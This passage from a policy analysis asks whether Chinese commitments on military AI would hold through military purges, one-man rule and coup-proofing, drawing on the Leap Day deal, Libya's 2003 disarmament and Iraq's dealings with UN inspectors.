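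The terms also helped. Both superpowers had finished large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could go on testing underground, so the gain from cheating was small. Secret cheating was also difficult, because an explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect and analyse. In the game, T was low and the successors were almost certain to renew. Relations soon got worse, mainly because the Soviet leaders objected to the American escalation in Vietnam, but the two governments still negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty during Johnson's presidency, according to the U.S. State Department's history of the period.

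Washington's behaviour mattered too. Within days, Johnson publicly confirmed that the United States would continue to support the treaty. The historian Simon Miles argues in *Envisioning Détente* (2016) that the administration's response to Khrushchev's fall made relations more stable. If McCone's guess had persuaded Johnson to prepare for a Soviet breach, for example by getting ready to resume atmospheric tests, the new Soviet leaders might have concluded that the Americans were about to cheat.

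### The Leap Day deal, 2012

North Korea's "Leap Day" deal with the United States lasted 16 days. Negotiators from the two countries had been talking since July 2011 and had the outline of a bargain by mid-December. Then North Korea's ruler, Kim Jong-il, died, and his son Kim Jong-un took over. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) described the deal as all but formally agreed when the death threw the process into doubt. The two governments announced the deal on 29 February 2012, ten weeks after the succession.

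North Korea agreed to stop nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at its Yongbyon complex, and to let international inspectors back in. The United States would supply 240,000 tons of food aid. On 16 March North Korea announced that it would put a satellite into orbit, using rocket technology that the UN Security Council had forbidden it to use. It launched the rocket on 13 April, and the deal collapsed.

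The American negotiator, Glyn Davies, blamed the succession. In the Council of American Ambassadors' *North Korea's New Leadership Fails its First Diplomatic Test*, he wrote that Kim Jong-un gave up better relations with Washington to consolidate power at home. A launch for the centenary of his grandfather's birth would make the young ruler look strong and please the army. In that case, the succession made breaking the deal more valuable, even though the same diplomats were still in charge of it.

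There is evidence, however, that the decision to launch came earlier. Brookings' *North Korea* describes a North Korean official talking at length on 15 December 2011, just before Kim Jong-il's death, about the country's right to launch satellites, and considers it likely that Kim had already decided to go ahead. If so, his son could hardly have cancelled the launch. The succession would still have mattered, since an established ruler can reverse his own decision more easily than an heir can reverse his late father's, but the negotiations would have been in trouble before Kim died.

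Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control specialist, blamed the drafting. In Arms Control Wonk's *Rockets and the Leap Day Deal* (2012), he pointed out that the two sides had never written an agreed text and had instead issued separate statements that differed. The North Korean version promised to stop "long-range missile launches" but left out the phrase "of any kind", which had appeared in a 1999 formula that probably covered satellites. Davies had warned the North Koreans that any launch would end the deal, but Lewis replied that telling them did not mean they had agreed. When North Korea announced its launch, it said it had made clear throughout the talks that the deal did not cover satellites.

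Crisis Group's *The DPRK's Reagan Strategy* (2012) argued that Kim Jong-un and his advisers must have approved the February deal and knew what they would lose by launching, but expected more from military strength than from diplomacy. It rejected the idea that the launch was a blunder or the result of a split in the leadership.

The case is therefore weak evidence that a change of leader destroys agreements. Nobody purged the negotiators, and the new ruler adopted his father's bargain after a ten-week delay. His government then broke that bargain, or exploited a gap in it, because it valued the launch more than the food. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI also lacks an agreed text, so a new official in Beijing could disown it without repudiating anyone.

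### Which contacts has the Chinese army lost?

The purges in China have so far left its leading civilian negotiators in place, so their effect on foreign contacts is clearest in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Researchers at the US National Defense University record every publicly known meeting between senior PLA officers and foreign counterparts, every joint exercise and every port call abroad. Saunders and King used these records to compare activity from 2018 to 2025 in *From Pandemic to Purges* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026). Activity collapsed during the Covid-19 pandemic, began to recover in 2023 and reached a post-pandemic peak in 2024, still below its earlier level. It fell again in 2025, but unevenly.

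| Activity | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings between senior officers and foreign counterparts | 86 | 53 |
| Of which abroad | 43 | 18 |
| Meetings held by Zhang Youxia | 9 | 1 |
| Meetings held by the defence minister, Dong Jun | 57 | 43 |
| Joint exercises with foreign forces | 29 | 25 |
| Port calls abroad | 35 | 22 |

Saunders and King conclude that the purges almost certainly caused the fall in meetings. Officers under investigation are usually barred from travelling abroad or meeting foreigners, and by 2025 few others had the rank to receive a foreign minister of defence. When Li Shangfu disappeared as defence minister in 2023, Zhang Youxia and He Weidong took over his duties and held 22 meetings with foreigners between September and December. But two years later He Weidong was gone and Zhang was probably under investigation. At the 2024 Xiangshan Forum, the army's annual security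 conference in Beijing, four senior officers held 25 meetings. In 2025 Defence Minister Dong Jun was the only one available, and he held 13.

The purges explain only part of the fall. Dong kept his job but accounts for 14 of the 33 lost meetings. He met no foreign counterparts from January to March 2025, when he was reportedly under investigation, which supports Saunders and King. But he also stayed away from that year's Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, where he had held ten bilateral meetings the year before. Beijing may have wanted to promote its own conference, or to keep him from meeting the new American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Dong later spoke to Hegseth by video in September and met him in Malaysia in October, so the most important contact continued while less urgent ones lapsed.

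The purges had little effect on China's joint exercises and port calls. China held about as many joint exercises in 2025 as in 2023, and port calls fell mostly because of scheduling, such as the movements of a hospital ship. Lower-ranking officers can carry out the plans for these activities without a general's personal attention. This is mildly encouraging for AI agreements, because an existing routine, such as a monthly test of a crisis line, might continue even if the generals above it are removed. However, China's main exercise partners are countries such as Russia, and it has few such routines with the United States.

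### The general who met Jake Sullivan

Zhang Youxia is the contact Washington misses most. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, met him in Beijing in August 2024, after the two armies had resumed contacts that China suspended over Taiwan. No senior American official is known to have met him since, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. American officials had long valued CMC vice-chairmen such as Zhang above the defence minister, because the ministry does not command troops. Zhang also knew the United States a little from a week-long tour with a military delegation in 2012, when he was the only Chinese officer who wanted to fly in an Osprey aircraft.

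The meeting led to practical contact between American and Chinese regional commanders, and the head of China's Southern Theater Command visited Hawaii to discuss the South China Sea. StratNews Global's *China's Military Purge Raises Fresh Uncertainty Over Taiwan and U.S. Ties* reported in early 2026 that a plan to include the commanders responsible for Taiwan had stalled, and that several officers who were expected to take part appeared to have lost their posts. The commanders responsible for Taiwan would have to speak to each other if a drone there fired on the wrong ship.

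The loss can be exaggerated. David Stilwell, a former US Air Force general and diplomat who met Zhang on the 2012 trip, said that talks with CMC generals were usually perfunctory. Eric Hundman, an analyst of the Chinese military, told Reuters that they tended to be scripted. If Zhang only read out approved positions, another general can do the same. But a successor cannot quickly acquire his standing with Xi. Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official who had dealt with Zhang, thought he was the one serving officer who could give Xi objective advice on the army's weaknesses. If so, Zhang was perhaps also the officer most able to tell Xi that a promise to the Americans was not working.

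Contact with Americans may also have become more dangerous for Zhang's successors. The unproven claim that he passed them nuclear secrets gives ambitious officers a reason to keep such meetings short and bring witnesses. Beijing still let him travel to Moscow in November 2025, when he was probably already under suspicion. Saunders and King suggest that a lower-ranking envoy would have offended Russia, and that Russia was very unlikely to let Zhang defect. China has shown nothing like Stalin's hostility to diplomats as a class, but even an officer who doesn't fear execution could decide that an unscripted conversation with an American is not worth the risk.

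Saunders and King expect meetings to stay below normal until Xi names permanent replacements, probably by the 2027 party congress. Until then, the senior Chinese officers available to negotiate the two militaries' promised memorandum on crisis communication are Zhang Shengmin, a discipline specialist, and Dong, who has no seat on the CMC.

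## Does one-man rule make agreements easier to sign and harder to keep?

The Central Military Commission has only two members left, so a foreign government that negotiates with China about military AI is in effect negotiating with Xi. One-man rule should make an agreement easier to sign, because a ruler who needs nobody's consent can decide quickly. But he can drop the agreement just as quickly, and so can whoever replaces him.

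### Measuring one-man rule

Scholars measure personalisation by asking who holds particular powers. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz published the best-known index in 2018. They answered eight questions for each year of each dictatorship from 1946 to 2010 and used a statistical model to combine the answers into a score between 0 and 1. The data end two years before Xi took over, but the questions can be applied, at least roughly, to China under him.

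| Question | China under Xi |
|---|---|
| Does the ruler personally control the security services? | Yes |
| Does he choose the members of the party's top committee? | Yes, at least since 2022 |
| Does that committee simply approve his decisions? | Disputed |
| Does high office depend on loyalty to him? | Largely |
| Does he control military promotions? | Yes |
| Does he purge officers without a fair trial? | Yes |
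| Did he found the ruling party? | No |
| Has he created a new armed force loyal to him? | No |

In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright treats party dominance, military rule and personalism as separate dimensions that can each rise or fall over time. This approach suits a hybrid regime such as China.

Other scholars have built measures of personalism, and *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares six of them in a study of economic growth. Wherever autocracies did worse than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in the personalist ones. Growth provides little direct evidence of whether governments keep promises, but the result suggests that these measures capture a real difference in how governments work.

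### Fewer vetoes and fewer defenders

A simple calculation shows why the number of decision-makers matters. Suppose, using invented odds, that each member of a ruling group independently has an 80 per cent chance of liking a proposed agreement, and later a 20 per cent chance of wanting to scrap it.

| Whose consent is needed | Chance of signing | Chance of scrapping it later |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 80% | 20% |
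| Any three of five colleagues | 94% | 6% |
| All five colleagues | 33% | 0.03% |

A single ruler signs agreements more readily than a group in which every member has a veto, but he is far more likely to change his mind later. A group that decides by majority signs more readily than he does and is less likely to reverse its decision. One-man rule therefore makes signing easier only where the alternative is consensus, which is roughly how China's Politburo Standing Committee worked under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao.

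A purge can produce one-man rule without changing any formal rule. If it leaves the five colleagues afraid to disagree with the leader, they no longer decide independently, and the calculation gives the same result as for the single ruler in the first row. The agreement also loses its defenders. Under collective rule, a ministry that benefits from a deal can argue for it when the leader loses interest, but in a personalist regime that argument may look like disloyalty.

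### Why personalist rulers want the bomb

The best statistics on whether personalist rulers accept limits on a dangerous technology come from research on nuclear weapons. For years, studies found that regime type made little difference to which states pursued the bomb. In *Making It Personal* (2014), Way and Weeks argued that scholars had missed the effect by treating all autocracies as one group when comparing them with democracies.

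On this account, a personalist ruler wants protection from foreign enemies but fears his own generals, so he hesitates to build a strong army. A nuclear programme solves the problem because it gives military power to scientists, who are unlikely to stage a coup. The ruler also has few colleagues who could object to the cost or to the sanctions that may follow.

In a draft of their article, Way and Weeks (2012) tested this for 1946 to 2009, using eight questions much like those in the later index and two rival lists of nuclear programmes. On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 per cent of their years in power, against 2.1 per cent for all other governments. On the other, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 per cent. After allowing for wealth, military and industrial resources and number of neighbours, the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were about five or six times higher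 for personalist regimes.

Some of that gap comes from slow programmes. Libya pursued a bomb for 33 years without building one, and each of those years counts separately as a year of pursuit. Way and Weeks therefore also analysed only when programmes began. In one model, personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely to start one in a given year. But the lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, and some versions of this result were not statistically significant at the usual level.

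With so few cases, many explanations can fit the data. In *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (2023), Solingen and Malnight endorsed a 2016 reanalysis by Mark Bell, who found that no variable consistently explained or predicted which states sought nuclear weapons. Solingen and Malnight put more weight on whether a ruling coalition wants to open its economy to the world. Kaplow argued in 2024 that the causes of proliferation have changed over time, so an average over six decades may not describe any particular period well.

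The ruler's biography may also matter more than his institutions. According to research described on Arms Control Wonk (2015), leaders who had taken part in a rebellion were five times more likely to seek nuclear weapons than similar leaders who had not. Mao Zedong was both a former rebel and, in Way and Weeks's data, a personalist ruler. Xi rose through the Party's ranks, so if having been a rebel is what leads rulers to seek nuclear weapons, the nuclear record is a poor guide to how he would act.

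Seeking nuclear weapons also doesn't always mean breaking a promise. India, Israel and Pakistan built them without ever joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whereas Iraq and Libya had joined and pursued them in secret. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, adds that personalist rulers are less likely to succeed, and cites Muammar Gaddafi's dismantling of Libya's state institutions. This offers little reassurance about China, whose state and AI companies are highly capable, so a secret programme there would not fail for the reasons Libya's did.

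### Libya's secret talks, 2003

Gaddafi's government is also the clearest example of a personalist regime that gave up a weapons programme by agreement. He seized power in 1969, began seeking a bomb the next year, and continued after Libya ratified the NPT in 1975. Libya ratified the treaty because the Soviet Union required it before supplying a research reactor, according to the book chapter *They Will Laugh at Us*.

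In March 2003, as the United States invaded Iraq, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, approached British intelligence through a channel that the two sides had opened to deal with the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing. Tobey (2017), who had served on President George W. Bush's national security staff, reconstructed the talks in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, partly from interviews with nine former American, British and international officials.

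Kusa admitted in April that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed, but he wanted a reward before any checks. Stephen Kappes of the CIA refused to offer anything until Libya had verifiably disarmed. Further meetings in May and August settled nothing. In September Gaddafi met Kappes in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986, raged at the United States for nearly 15 minutes, and then calmly said he wanted to "clean the file". He objected to inspections but would allow "visits".

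On 3 October German and Italian authorities diverted a ship bound for Libya and found five containers holding thousands of parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The Libyans said that people who knew nothing of the talks had ordered the parts before the talks began. If that was true, one part of the state was still buying what its ruler was offering to give up, because he had told so few people.

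The same secrecy hampered the American and British experts who arrived later that month. Libyan staff did not know who the visitors were or who had authorised them, and some seemed to suspect that Gaddafi was testing their loyalty. Libya did not admit until December, after the Americans and British had shown how much they knew, that it had a nuclear weapons programme, 25 tons of mustard agent and weapon designs bought from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Even then, its negotiators spent six hours in London resisting a clear public statement. Prime Minister Tony Blair telephoned Gaddafi on 18 December, and Libya's foreign minister made the announcement the next day.

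Libya disarmed quickly once the order had gone down the ranks. In January 2004 the Americans flew out two tons of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, along with missile guidance sets and key centrifuge parts. In March a ship took the rest, including the remaining parts for thousands of centrifuges, a uranium conversion plant and long-range Scud missiles with their launchers. *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) reports that Libya let inspectors into ten nuclear sites it had never disclosed. Donald Mahley, who led the removal, said his hosts nearly always gave him quick access to whatever he asked to see, in contrast to the obstruction inspectors had met in Iraq.

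### Who decided, and what they kept back

Gaddafi made the final decision, but others influenced it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, and described two camps in *Giving Up on the Bomb*, published by the Wilson Center. Radicals, parts of the army and people who profited from black-market purchases wanted to keep the nuclear programme. Others wanted to end sanctions and revive the oil industry, and they persuaded Gaddafi. Neither camp could overrule him, and the programme's supporters had no formal vote to block the deal.

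The American side was hardly more open. The State and Defense Departments did not know about the last round of talks in London, and Robert Joseph, the White House official who led it, believed it succeeded because they did not know. Bush gave his negotiators no detailed written orders. So a democracy also made this deal easier to sign by excluding the people who might have objected.

Libya's compliance was incomplete. After Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities found several hundred undeclared munitions filled with mustard agent. Almost a decade after the deal, only about half of the declared chemical agents and their ingredients had been destroyed, partly because foreign governments had lost interest. Libya complied much better with the nuclear part of the deal. The most important nuclear equipment left the country within months, so Gaddafi could not have restarted the programme simply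 by changing his mind.

### What other rulers learned in 2011

Libya asked for a security guarantee but did not get one. According to Saif al-Islam, one of his father's hardest worries was that giving up the programme would make it easier for Western powers to back an uprising against him. The officials Braut-Hegghammer met two years later already felt cheated, because the economic gains were small and foreigners still treated them as second-class partners.

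An uprising began in Libya in February 2011. In March Western states started bombing Gaddafi's forces under a UN Security Council resolution to protect civilians, and in October rebels killed him. Bush and Blair had both left office by then. North Korea called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, boasted that Iran had not done the same.

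The 2011 intervention did not, strictly speaking, break the 2003 bargain, which contained no promise to leave Gaddafi in power. Had he kept his weapons program, he probably still would not have had a bomb by then. Libyan officials thought in 2003 that they were five years from one, but Braut-Hegghammer considers that unrealistic. Other rulers nonetheless act on the belief that he was betrayed.

The lesson American officials drew in public was probably wrong too. Vice President Dick Cheney liked to point out that Gaddafi disarmed five days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. *They Will Laugh at Us* concludes that Gaddafi was ready to give up the programme before then, and that seeing Saddam captured made him hesitate until his Western counterparts called again to reassure him. On this reading, fear alone did not persuade him, and he disarmed only when he thought the Americans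 would stop threatening him if he complied.

An agreement limiting China's most advanced AI would raise a similar question. Xi would want to know what he could rely on after accepting the limit, and the U.S. president offering him assurances leaves office in January 2029.

### How China's nuclear policy moved towards Xi

In March 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to two to remove the president's limit of two consecutive terms. Xi's real power comes from his two party posts, which had never had a formal limit, so the vote gave him no new authority, though it removed the best public sign of when he would leave. A longer expected stay in office could make him more likely to keep an agreement he values, but the vote also made a fairly predictable handover unpredictable.

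Nuclear policy is an example of how decision-making below Xi Jinping has changed. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, argues that Xi raised the political importance of nuclear weapons, freed the military from limits set by earlier leaders, and pushed civilian experts aside. Mao and Deng Xiaoping had kept the arsenal small, and Deng had put economic growth first. Nuclear scientists, many of whom favoured restraint, once had direct access to the leadership.

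Zhao's best evidence is how surprised Chinese experts were. In 2021 foreign researchers using satellite images found three large fields of new missile silos in northern China. Shortly before, senior Chinese specialists, including military ones, had written that the existing force was largely adequate. Many learned of the silos from foreigners, and some Chinese security scholars dismissed the reports as Western disinformation. Some senior civilian experts raised doubts in the limited internal debates over silos, but the military's view won and the doubters went quiet.

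Zhao also writes that when a leader gives only general instructions, officials guess what he wants and try to exceed it, because falling short is more dangerous. This may explain why the Rocket Force has begun to use slogans about fighting and winning wars, though China has long described its nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Zhao found little sign that experts had debated what the slogans meant, and suspects that some were displays of loyalty.

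This account is plausible but hard to check, because part of it rests on private conversations with people Zhao does not name. Experts may have been surprised because secrecy had increased, so their surprise does not prove that they previously had much influence over the size of the arsenal. Other scholars explain the build-up mainly as a reaction to American missile defences and precision weapons. Zhao replies that silos are a poor answer to missile defence and that the build-up was much faster than any change in American forces.

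Leveringhaus, in *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements*, also finds that China's community of nuclear experts has shrunk and become more politicised. Her article cites Zhao in places, so it is not fully independent support. She attributes the change partly to ordinary causes, such as retirements and the pandemic, and considers its effects unknown. Under earlier leaders, these experts helped bring China to sign the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, so the change could matter when China next negotiates a technical agreement.

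### Is AI policy made the same way?

China's civilian AI policy is more open than its nuclear policy. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules that would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of the data used to train their chatbots. Companies and legal scholars objected, and the final rules in July required companies only to take effective measures to improve it. AI scientists have also given lectures to the Politburo, most recently in April 2025. Private companies and universities hold the knowledge and publish much of their work, so Xi could not easily run the field through a small circle of officials.

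But the leadership can still override this process. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, reportedly on Xi's personal order. Zhao's account probably fits military AI much better, because military AI falls under the CMC, its rules are secret and civilian experts have little standing to question them. So if China made a promise about testing commercial models, informed people could explain what it required, whereas the Shenzhen understanding would depend on this closed military system.

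### How much is Xi's word worth?

A foreign diplomat might reasonably conclude that a personal promise from Xi is the strongest commitment China can make, because no minister or general could contradict him. Libya shows how effective an order from such a leader can be. Officials who had stonewalled inspectors in October were giving them access a few months later.

Xi's order has to be specific, though. He has said that AI must always remain under human control, but he also wants an army that can fight and win wars with intelligent weapons. If officials try to exceed his wishes, as Zhao describes, an ambitious commander has to guess which wish matters more, and nothing published since Shenzhen makes that clear. Xi may also never learn that his order isn't being carried out as he intended, because subordinates tend to hide bad news.

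No one below Xi can stop him from changing his mind. Zhao notes that public health experts could not question the strict Zero Covid policy because Xi had endorsed it. Xi defended the policy at the party congress in October 2022, but in early December, after protests in several cities, the government dropped most of it, leaving hospitals little time to prepare for the wave of infections.

Breaking his word in public would still harm Xi. Tobey observes that embarrassment can be fatal to despots because it damages their appearance of total control. This gives Xi some reason to honour what he has put his name to, such as the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but much less reason to honour the Shenzhen rule on military operations, which the public knows only from an American official's interview. Xi's commitments are therefore stronger than anyone else's in China, and strongest when he has made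 them openly and in terms his officers can follow.

### After Xi

Xi will be 74 at the 2027 party congress, and a fourth term is the most likely outcome. *What Zhang Youxia’s Purge Could Mean for China’s 21st Party Congress*, a 2026 RSIS commentary by Manoj Kewalramani, describes several other possibilities. Xi could stay on with a chosen successor as vice-president. He could also give up his other posts and remain only as chairman of the Central Military Commission. He would then still have the final say on military AI, but someone else would be responsible for the civilian dialogue and the channel for reporting accidents.

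Xi has no apparent successor. Hu Jintao joined the Standing Committee as the likely next leader ten years before taking over, and Xi joined in the same position five years before becoming leader. The committee chosen in 2022 includes nobody in that position. Rulers have good reason to avoid naming an heir, because an heir quickly gathers his own followers. Mao had his chosen successor, Lin Biao, written into the Party's constitution in 1969, and Lin died two years later while fleeing the country after an alleged coup plot.

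Illness or death could end Xi's rule at any time. An average man of 74 in a rich country has roughly a one-in-six chance of dying within five years, and Xi presumably gets better medical care than average. That implies a risk of no more than 3 or 4 per cent a year, much lower than the rate at which purges have removed senior officers. But an agreement that depends on his personal authority could fail if he died or became too ill to govern.

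Kewalramani expects any successor to be much weaker than Xi, and suggests that removing a general of Zhang Youxia's stature may have been partly meant to keep the army from challenging the handover. The generals Xi appoints next will probably be younger and more deferential to him, but a new leader could not count on the same deference. He might need the army's support so badly that he would hesitate to enforce an unpopular limit on its weapons, even if he agreed with it.

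Mao's death in September 1976 is the closest Chinese precedent. Within a month his successors had arrested his widow and her allies, and by the end of 1978 Deng was displacing Mao's chosen heir, Hua Guofeng. Yet Mao's understanding with the United States, set out in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, survived these changes, as well as Richard Nixon's resignation in 1974. The two countries opened full diplomatic relations in January 1979. Deng abandoned much of Mao's domestic policy, but he kept the understanding with the United States because he shared Mao's fear of the Soviet Union and wanted American technology and trade.

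## How does coup-proofing hinder inspection?

Xi needs protection from the army, as would a successor who needed its support. Rulers usually protect themselves by coup-proofing, which can weaken an agreement even when the ruler wants to keep it. The rival agencies it creates struggle to carry out one promise together, and the ruler has good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from the agencies that guard him. Iraq's dealings with the United Nations between 1991 and 2003 are the best-documented example, because American forces captured the government's records.

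### Why rulers fear their own officials

Dictators who lose power by irregular means usually lose it to people who worked for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 in ways their constitutions did not provide for. Among the 303 cases with a clear cause, insiders such as officers, ministers and party colleagues removed 205 leaders, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

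The count explains where a ruler looks for danger, but it leaves out rulers who died in office, so it does not measure any ruler's chance of being overthrown. Svolik also separates rulers whose allies can still threaten them from those who have gathered so much power that nobody inside the regime can. These stronger rulers tend to lose power in other ways. Stalin died of a stroke, Gaddafi fell to an uprising, and a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein. A ruler who is safe from insiders may accept a weak army or ruinous sanctions to stay that way.

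### How a ruler makes a coup harder

A coup succeeds when a small group seizes a vital part of the state and everyone else quickly accepts the result. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how the rulers of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia made this difficult.

Coup-proofing rulers such as Saddam Hussein began by filling the most sensitive posts with relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of their own sect. Such groups are usually too small to run a whole army. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1 per cent of Iraqis, or roughly 22,000 people. About 14 per cent of the population were men aged 20 to 39, so the tribe could supply only some 3,000 men of that age. That is enough for bodyguards and secret police, but a single army division needs about 10,000 ordinary soldiers.

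The ruler therefore still needs a large army that he does not trust, and he builds a second one to balance it. Its commanders report to him, bypassing the defence ministry. This parallel army only has to be able to stop disloyal troops near the capital, not win a civil war. In the late 1990s Iraq had 18 regular divisions, six Republican Guard divisions and four brigades of the still more trusted Special Republican Guard. Saudi Arabia stationed its National Guard between the capital and the regular army.

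Under coup-proofing, several security agencies watch the army and one another, and each reports directly to the ruler. An officer who wants to recruit someone into a plot cannot know whether that person is an informer, and the head of one agency cannot join a plot without worrying about the other agencies.

Caitlin Talmadge's book *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how rulers who fear a coup tend to promote officers in the regular forces for loyalty, limit realistic training, insist on approving troop movements themselves and discourage units from communicating directly with their neighbours. These measures make it harder for officers to organise a conspiracy, but also to coordinate in battle. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, Saddam at first held back the Republican Guard. The regular army reached the city of Khorramshahr within days but could not take it until he sent the Guard in, and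 even then he returned one unit to protect Baghdad. Talmadge found that when he relaxed these controls on some units later in the war, those units fought better. A ruler can therefore loosen coup-proofing when he fears a foreign enemy more than his own generals.

Coup-proofing is popular, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, and then Hafez al-Asad ruled for three decades. Powell (2017) cites several studies in which coup-proofing reduced the likelihood of coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, using data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that it gives rulers time but leaves the underlying risk high. If so, even a long-serving ruler has reason to keep these arrangements in place.

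### Why rival agencies make a promise harder to keep

Suppose a government promises that no AI system will choose targets without human approval, and that five separate forces and agencies use such systems. If each has a 90 per cent chance of complying fully, independently of the others, the chance that all five comply is only 59 per cent. Somebody has to check all five and correct any that fail. In a coup-proofed state, each treats the others as possible traitors, so an official from one cannot simply ask to see another's records. A new compliance office would look like one more rival. Only the ruler can order all five to open up, and he has little time to follow the details.

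To confirm that a state has destroyed a weapon, an inspector needs to know who held it, who moved it, where it went and who gave the order. If the ruler's most trusted units did the work, the answers also reveal who those units are, how they communicate and where they can be found, which a plotter or a foreign intelligence agency would want to know. A ruler who has complied may therefore still refuse access, and foreigners cannot easily distinguish him from a cheat such as the Soviet Union, which ran a secret germ-weapons programme.

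### Iraq destroys the evidence, 1991

The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991, after the Gulf War, required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The UN commission UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check that it had done so. Severe sanctions, in place since Iraq invaded Kuwait, would remain until the Council was satisfied, but nothing obliged the Council to lift them at any particular point.

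Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reconstructed Iraq's response to inspections from captured records and the private papers of Iraqi scientists. In an Oxford lecture, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) said the senior scientists wanted to declare everything at once. The programmes had thousands of employees and large, recognisable buildings, and inspectors could go anywhere. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, overruled the scientists and decided to admit only what foreigners already knew. Other officials seldom challenged him because they assumed he spoke for Saddam.

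The cover-up failed within weeks. Iraqi intelligence officers complained in memos that they could not keep up the false stories, and inspectors photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, offered the Iraqis a way to save face by suggesting they had misread the resolution. They insisted they had no nuclear weapons programme, then admitted to it a few days later.

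Iraq still had thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some biological ones. Its security services secretly burned them, blew them up or poured the chemicals into the ground. Several officials later explained separately that they had feared an attack if they admitted to having more weapons. Iraq had now destroyed most of what it was supposed to destroy, along with the means of proving it. If an inspector knows that a factory filled 1,000 shells and finds the remains of 600, no interview can establish what happened to the other 400.

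In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was hiding things mainly to keep its options open. This was reasonable at the time. The book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports that Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's uranium centrifuge research, recalled Saddam at first ordering the work to resume. But by 1992 UN inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq no longer threatened its neighbours and that their remaining work was essentially accounting. In Braut-Hegghammer's view, intelligence agencies never seriously revisited their first conclusion.

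### The search reaches Saddam's guards, 1993–1998

Iraq refused long-term monitoring until November 1993. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported that the regime saw inspectors' presence as a sign that sanctions would continue.

In 1995 UNSCOM found strong evidence of a biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it, since Iraq had admitted the rest. Kamel warned that a confession would lead inspectors to reopen every other file. They compromised by claiming, implausibly, that Iraq had made large quantities of biological agents but never put them into weapons. In August Kamel fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraqi officials did not know what he would reveal, so they put documents, microfiches and computer disks in a henhouse on his chicken farm, and a security officer hinted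 that the inspectors should look there.

The CIA later concluded that Iraq was genuinely trying to come clean and that major concealment ended in 1995. At the time, however, the disclosures convinced foreign governments that Iraq had deceived them for four years. UNSCOM's investigation into how Iraq had hidden so much led it to the Special Security Organization.

Saddam Hussein put one of Iraq's security agencies in charge of hiding weapons because he trusted it most. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) explains that the agency's main job was to spy on other spies and on the ruling Baath Party. Helfont draws on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who argued that Saddam obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s to protect this agency. To prove that it no longer hid weapons, he would have had to open his main defence against a coup to the inspectors.

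He had good reason to fear doing so. The United States wanted him gone, and in 1996 his agents broke up a CIA-backed plot among Iraqi officers. American intelligence agencies also worked with UNSCOM, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that the agencies had used inspection teams to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications. After the inspectors left in December 1998, American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days. They targeted suspected weapons sites, but also bases of the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard.

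Scott Ritter led many of the searches for Iraq's concealment system and resigned in August 1998, complaining of weak American support. In *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (2000), he nonetheless argued that Iraq had disarmed in substance, even though its accounts had gaps. His view is somewhat more credible because he had pressed harder than most for access.

### Orders that officials did not follow, 2002–2003

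The Security Council demanded a new declaration in November 2002, and Iraq produced thousands of pages. Saddam and his ministers then ordered full cooperation, including visits without Iraqi minders. Many officials still held back, and the head of the monitoring directorate spent hours pleading with his staff to believe that the order was real and that disobeying it would mean war. Some obeyed. Others hid centrifuge designs and documents, in a few cases in their own gardens, because they hoped to sell them or were waiting for the regime to fall.

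*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes these as principal-agent problems, in which a leader cannot fully observe or control the people acting for him. For years Iraqi officials had seen that hiding information was safe and revealing it was dangerous. A subordinate had little to gain by being the first to act on a new instruction, particularly if Saddam might change his mind.

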